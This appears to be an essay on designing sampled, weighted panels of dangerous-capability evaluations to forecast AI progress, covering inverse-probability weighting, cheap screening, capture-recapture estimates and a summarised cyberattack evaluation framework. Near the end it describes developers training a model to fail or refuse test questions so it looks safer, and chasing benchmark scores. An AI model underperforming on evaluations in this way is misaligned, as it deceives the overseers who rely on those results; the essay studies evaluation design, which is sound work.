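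Since these lists omit different things, it is probably best to start by combining them. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) proposes collecting test scenarios from usage logs, incident reports, experts' lists of risks and libraries of deliberate attacks on AI systems. Researchers would then divide the scenarios by features such as the type of task and the severity of the consequences. The paper presents this as a design principle rather than a fixed procedure. A design principle is enough for finding failures, but calculating an average requires exact probabilities of selection. Researchers would also have to merge duplicates so that a domain on three lists didn't get three chances of selection.

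### A list built from recorded misuse

Google DeepMind has used recorded misuse to choose tests of cyberattack skills. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. They borrowed an idea from inflation statistics, in which statisticians track the price of a "basket" of typical purchases. Their basket contains typical attacks, and the price is the time, effort and expertise an attacker needs. They proceeded as follows:

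1. They used the records, along with other databases of attacks, to select seven typical kinds of attack.
2. They combined data on past attacks with experts' cost estimates to find the stages that hold attackers up most.
3. They chose 50 challenges that test the skills needed at those stages, from an outside company's private library.
4. They ran an AI system on the challenges to judge which stages AI might make cheaper.

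This approach exposed a gap in existing tests, which had concentrated on exploiting software vulnerabilities and often left out other stages of an attack, such as avoiding detection. The model tested was an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long surpassed. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at staying hidden and similar tasks, but in only about 6% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. Evaluators who tested only exploitation would have underestimated how much the model could help an attacker.

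The overall score depends heavily on how the difficulty levels are weighted. The system solved 11 of the 50 challenges, or 22%, but 28 of the 50 were of medium difficulty, so that level counts for more than half of this figure. Weighting the four levels equally gives 43%. An estimate of success in real attacks would need weights that reflect how often attackers face each kind of obstacle, and neither figure uses such weights. The framework does include weights for individual techniques based on how common they are.

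Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion is sensible if the aim is to warn defenders, but it selects for expected progress, so AI will probably improve faster on these attacks than on cyberattacks in general. The misuse records also cover only what attackers tried with the AI available at the time, so they can't include attacks that only a better system would make possible.

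Inflation statisticians have a similar problem when new products appear, so they update their baskets. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating theirs. With each update, they would need to run the same AI systems on the old and new versions, because otherwise a change in the basket could look like a change in AI capabilities.

### Drawing the sample and weighting the results

If researchers gave every domain the same chance of selection, they might leave out some of the most dangerous ones. They can instead test the most severe domains every time and sample the rest. Unequal chances don't bias the average as long as researchers know them and weight by their inverse:

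estimated mean = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ).

N is the number of domains on the list, yᵢ is the measured rate of progress in domain i, πᵢ is that domain's inclusion probability, and the sum runs over the domains drawn. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. A domain with a one-in-ten chance of selection is weighted by ten, so it represents itself and nine domains that were not drawn. Weighting cannot correct for the omission of domains that had no chance of selection.

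Consider an invented list of 200 domains. Researchers always test the 20 severe ones and randomly draw 18 of the other 180.

| | On the list | Tested | Weight | Average doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe domains | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Other domains | 180 | 18 | 10 | 1 |

The plain average of the 38 tested domains is (20 × 3 + 18 × 1)/38 = 2.05 doublings a year. The weighted average is (20 × 3 + 10 × 18 × 1)/200 = 1.2. Over three years, the plain average implies about a 70-fold increase and the weighted average about a 12-fold increase. The sample is small, but if the standard deviation of the rates among the other domains is 0.8, a 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.9 to 1.5, which excludes the plain average.

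Testing more domains doesn't fix a skewed selection, as Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. In their dataset, users had rated every answer they received from language models, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. When the sample was 5% of the data, the correlation between an answer's rating and its selection was only 0.029. By Meng's identity, that shifts the sample average by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

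Kawano and colleagues cite a study of automated methods that use older systems' results to pick the most informative tests. The study found that none consistently beat a random subset of tests when the new system was more accurate than the systems the method had learned from. Forecasters of dangerous capabilities are mostly interested in these more accurate systems.

The design also depends on researchers not changing the sample after they see results. In the invented example, suppose nine of the 18 drawn domains average 0.4 doublings a year and the other nine average 1.6. If researchers drop the slow half because its results seem uninteresting, the weighted average becomes (60 + 180 × 1.6)/200 = 1.74 instead of 1.2. When a test saturates, they can safely replace it by choosing a harder test in the same domain and running some of the same AI systems on both. That requires continued access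 to old systems, which METR lacked for some of its measurements when it changed its task suite.

### Why an unbiased average is not a warning system

Suppose AI is improving dangerously fast in five of the 180 other domains. The chance that a random draw of 18 misses all five is

(162/180) × (161/179) × (160/178) × (159/177) × (158/176) = 0.59.

So the draw has only a 41% chance of including even one of them. To raise that to 95%, researchers would have to draw 81 of the 180, and they would still probably miss some of the five.

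The average can't reveal the danger either. If each of the five improves at six doublings a year, together they add 5 × 6/200 = 0.15 to the true average. In the estimate from a single draw, they add nothing if the draw misses them all and 10 × 6/200 = 0.3 if it catches one. These errors cancel out over many draws, which is what "unbiased" means, but researchers get only one draw. Even the exact average would barely change if five harmless domains became dangerous.

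Some statistical methods that reduce average error also make warnings less likely. When a domain has few test results, Kawano and colleagues move its estimate toward the value predicted from other domains, which reduces the typical error across domains. But suppose a domain has a measured rate of four doublings a year, the others average one, and true rates vary as much as the measurement errors. The adjusted estimate is then 2.5, so researchers who had agreed to raise an alarm at three wouldn't raise it. They would do better to use the unadjusted figure to decide when to test further, and the adjusted one only to estimate averages.

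### Screening every domain cheaply

Researchers can find the exceptions only by looking at every domain, so they could screen the whole list quickly and then study the flagged domains closely. Suppose the screen catches four in five of the fast domains and wrongly flags one in ten of the others. On the 180 domains in the example, it would flag about four of the five fast ones and 18 of the rest. Studying those 22 closely would take little more work than studying 18 drawn at random, but it would find about four fast domains instead of an average of 0.5.

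Studying some of the unflagged domains is just as important. Mertens and colleagues dropped every task that GPT-4 judged unpromising, so they can't tell what the screen missed. In this design, researchers would also randomly draw perhaps one in ten of the 158 unflagged domains for close study. Every domain would keep a chance of selection, so researchers could still estimate the average across all domains, and the extra results would show how often the screen fails.

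The screen should flag domains based on both how quickly AI is improving and how far it is from the threshold, because the date of a crossing depends on both. Researchers would need rough estimates of each. They could get a first estimate of the rate by running the same cheap tests on this year's systems and last year's.

The general index of AI capability could also help. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across seemingly different domains, so researchers could use the index to predict a system's score in each domain and flag any result far above the prediction. Nobody knows why the scores correlate, though. There may be a single underlying ability, or companies may work on many domains at once. If companies' choices explain the correlation, the index would predict scores poorly in domains they neglect.

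### AI as the screener

One candidate for a cheap screen is automated capability discovery, in which one AI system looks for what another can and can't do. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) calls the two systems the scientist and the subject. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new one, with instructions and a way to score it. It discards proposals that are too similar to existing tasks. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and the method stores the results as successes or failures.

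Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in both roles. This produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. At that price, 50 tasks in each of 200 domains would cost about $1,000, though tasks that take a current system hours would cost far more. People judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and largely agreed with the automatic scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

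The automatic judge accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones. That is the better error for a screen, because close study can correct a false alarm. But its verdicts agreed less well with human judgments on very difficult tasks, where a newly dangerous capability would be most likely to show up.

The method's coverage depends on which system proposes the tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them more creative or interdisciplinary. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several models as scientists. But all the tasks were text puzzles or questions that the subject answered in a single reply. Such a screen could miss all five fast domains in the example if each required long work with tools. A commercial AI system might also refuse to propose tasks in the most dangerous domains.

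Forecasters would have to adapt the method to measure progress. The scientist adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject, so success rates on newly invented tasks in different years aren't comparable. Researchers can avoid this by storing the tasks and giving them unchanged to later systems. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave all 1,330 tasks to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related method in which an AI system breaks a domain into many narrower capabilities and writes tasks for each. Software then tests a few, estimates the subject's performance on similar ones, and chooses whichever capability would be most informative to test next. This should map a domain with fewer tests. But since each choice depends on earlier results, a plain average of scores on the tested capabilities would be biased, so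 the method is better suited to the screen than to the random panel.

### When the list is incomplete

No list of dangerous capabilities will be complete. In the work with GPT-4o, about 20% of the tasks proposed by an automated search were still new after 5,000 rounds. Random sampling can correct for listed domains that researchers didn't draw, but not for domains they never listed.

Researchers can roughly estimate how many domains they have missed by having two teams compile lists independently. Suppose one team lists 120 domains, the other lists 100, and 80 appear on both. The first team has found 80% of the second team's domains. If it found the same share of all domains, there are 120/0.8 = 150. The combined list has 140, so about ten are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and recatching animals. The estimate is too low if both teams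 tend to think of the same domains, which is likely if they read the same safety policies. To reduce this problem, one team could work from occupational tasks and the other from threat pathways.

### When domains have no natural boundaries

Unlike animals, capability domains have no agreed boundaries, so "cyberattacks" could count as one domain or fifty, and the choice affects the average. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. If the same 16 tasks were split into four families of four, they would count as much as eight. Nguyen and Fithian use the same families, so their results also depend on this grouping.

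Researchers could deal with this by publishing the average under several reasonable groupings. Sherry and Thompson's medians for algorithms barely changed when they regrouped their problems, and a similar result for AI would be reassuring. Duplicates matter less for the date of the first dangerous crossing, since listing a domain twice doesn't change which one crosses first. The bigger risk there is a domain that is too broad, because researchers who average one fast-improving skill with nine slow ones may never notice the fast one.

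Some dangers arise only when capabilities or tools are combined. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI systems and specialised biological software may have capabilities together that evaluators miss when they test each alone. Two hundred domains make 19,900 pairs, far too many to test. Researchers could add whole projects to the list as separate domains, or sample pairs at random, but most combinations would remain untested.

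### When tasks are expensive to score

Verifiable tasks are not always cheap. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 to run one language model on a large benchmark suite. Open-ended tasks need expert graders as well, and a designer with a limited budget will be tempted to leave them out. Survey statisticians have a standard rule for this problem, which is to draw from each stratum in proportion to

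number of domains × standard deviation of their rates / √(cost per domain).

If an open-ended domain costs nine times as much to test as a verifiable one, the rule still includes open-ended domains, but only one for every three verifiable ones. This assumes that the list has equal numbers of each and that progress varies equally in both.

Researchers can also make each expert's time go further by combining human and AI grading:

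estimate = AI judge's average over all answers + average of (expert's grade − AI judge's grade) over a random sample.

Suppose an AI judge passes 60% of 1,000 answers. Experts regrade a random 100 of them and pass 51, where the AI judge had passed 63. The judge's pass rate on that sample was 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 12 = 48%. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Kawano and colleagues stress that this works only if the regraded answers are a random sample, or if researchers know each answer's chance of being regraded and weight accordingly. If experts regrade only answers that someone complained about, the correction will be biased.

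Neither method reduces the cost of creating the tasks. Epoch AI argues that building benchmarks from short, text-only, easily graded questions no longer works, and that the replacements take more time and money to build. A panel that covers many domains would probably need long-term public funding, because researchers would have to keep paying for tests on which AI showed no progress.

### When developers can train on the panel

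Publishing the panel would let developers target it. In the extreme case, which Epoch AI calls "benchmaxxing", developers pursue high scores while their models lag at the abilities the tests are meant to measure. A panel of dangerous capabilities could also tempt a developer to train a model to fail or refuse the test questions, so that it looks safer than it is.

Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions and independent checks of both the tests and the results. The challenges in the cyberattack study were also private. But private questions don't stop a developer from practising on the same kind of task. With a random panel, researchers can go further by publishing the full list and the selection rule while keeping the drawn domains secret. In the invented example, a developer would then have to prepare for all 180 of the less severe domains to be sure of covering the 18 that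 were drawn. The drawn domains wouldn't stay secret indefinitely, because evaluators usually test commercial systems on the developer's own computers, where the developer can see the questions. Researchers could replace part of the panel each year with newly drawn domains, and run the same systems on the old and new parts to make the results comparable.

One small example of a hidden test is Epoch AI's set of puzzles from a game it hasn't named. AI systems have improved at these puzzles, even though developers are unlikely to have trained on that game. If AI improved as fast on hidden domains as on well-known ones, targeting probably wouldn't explain most of the progress.

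Forecasters can't check results that are kept secret. Researchers could publish the averages for each stratum every year and release the full data on a domain once they retire that domain. They could send individual warnings privately to developers and governments, because publicly announcing that AI is improving quickly at a particular way of causing harm might attract people who want to use it.
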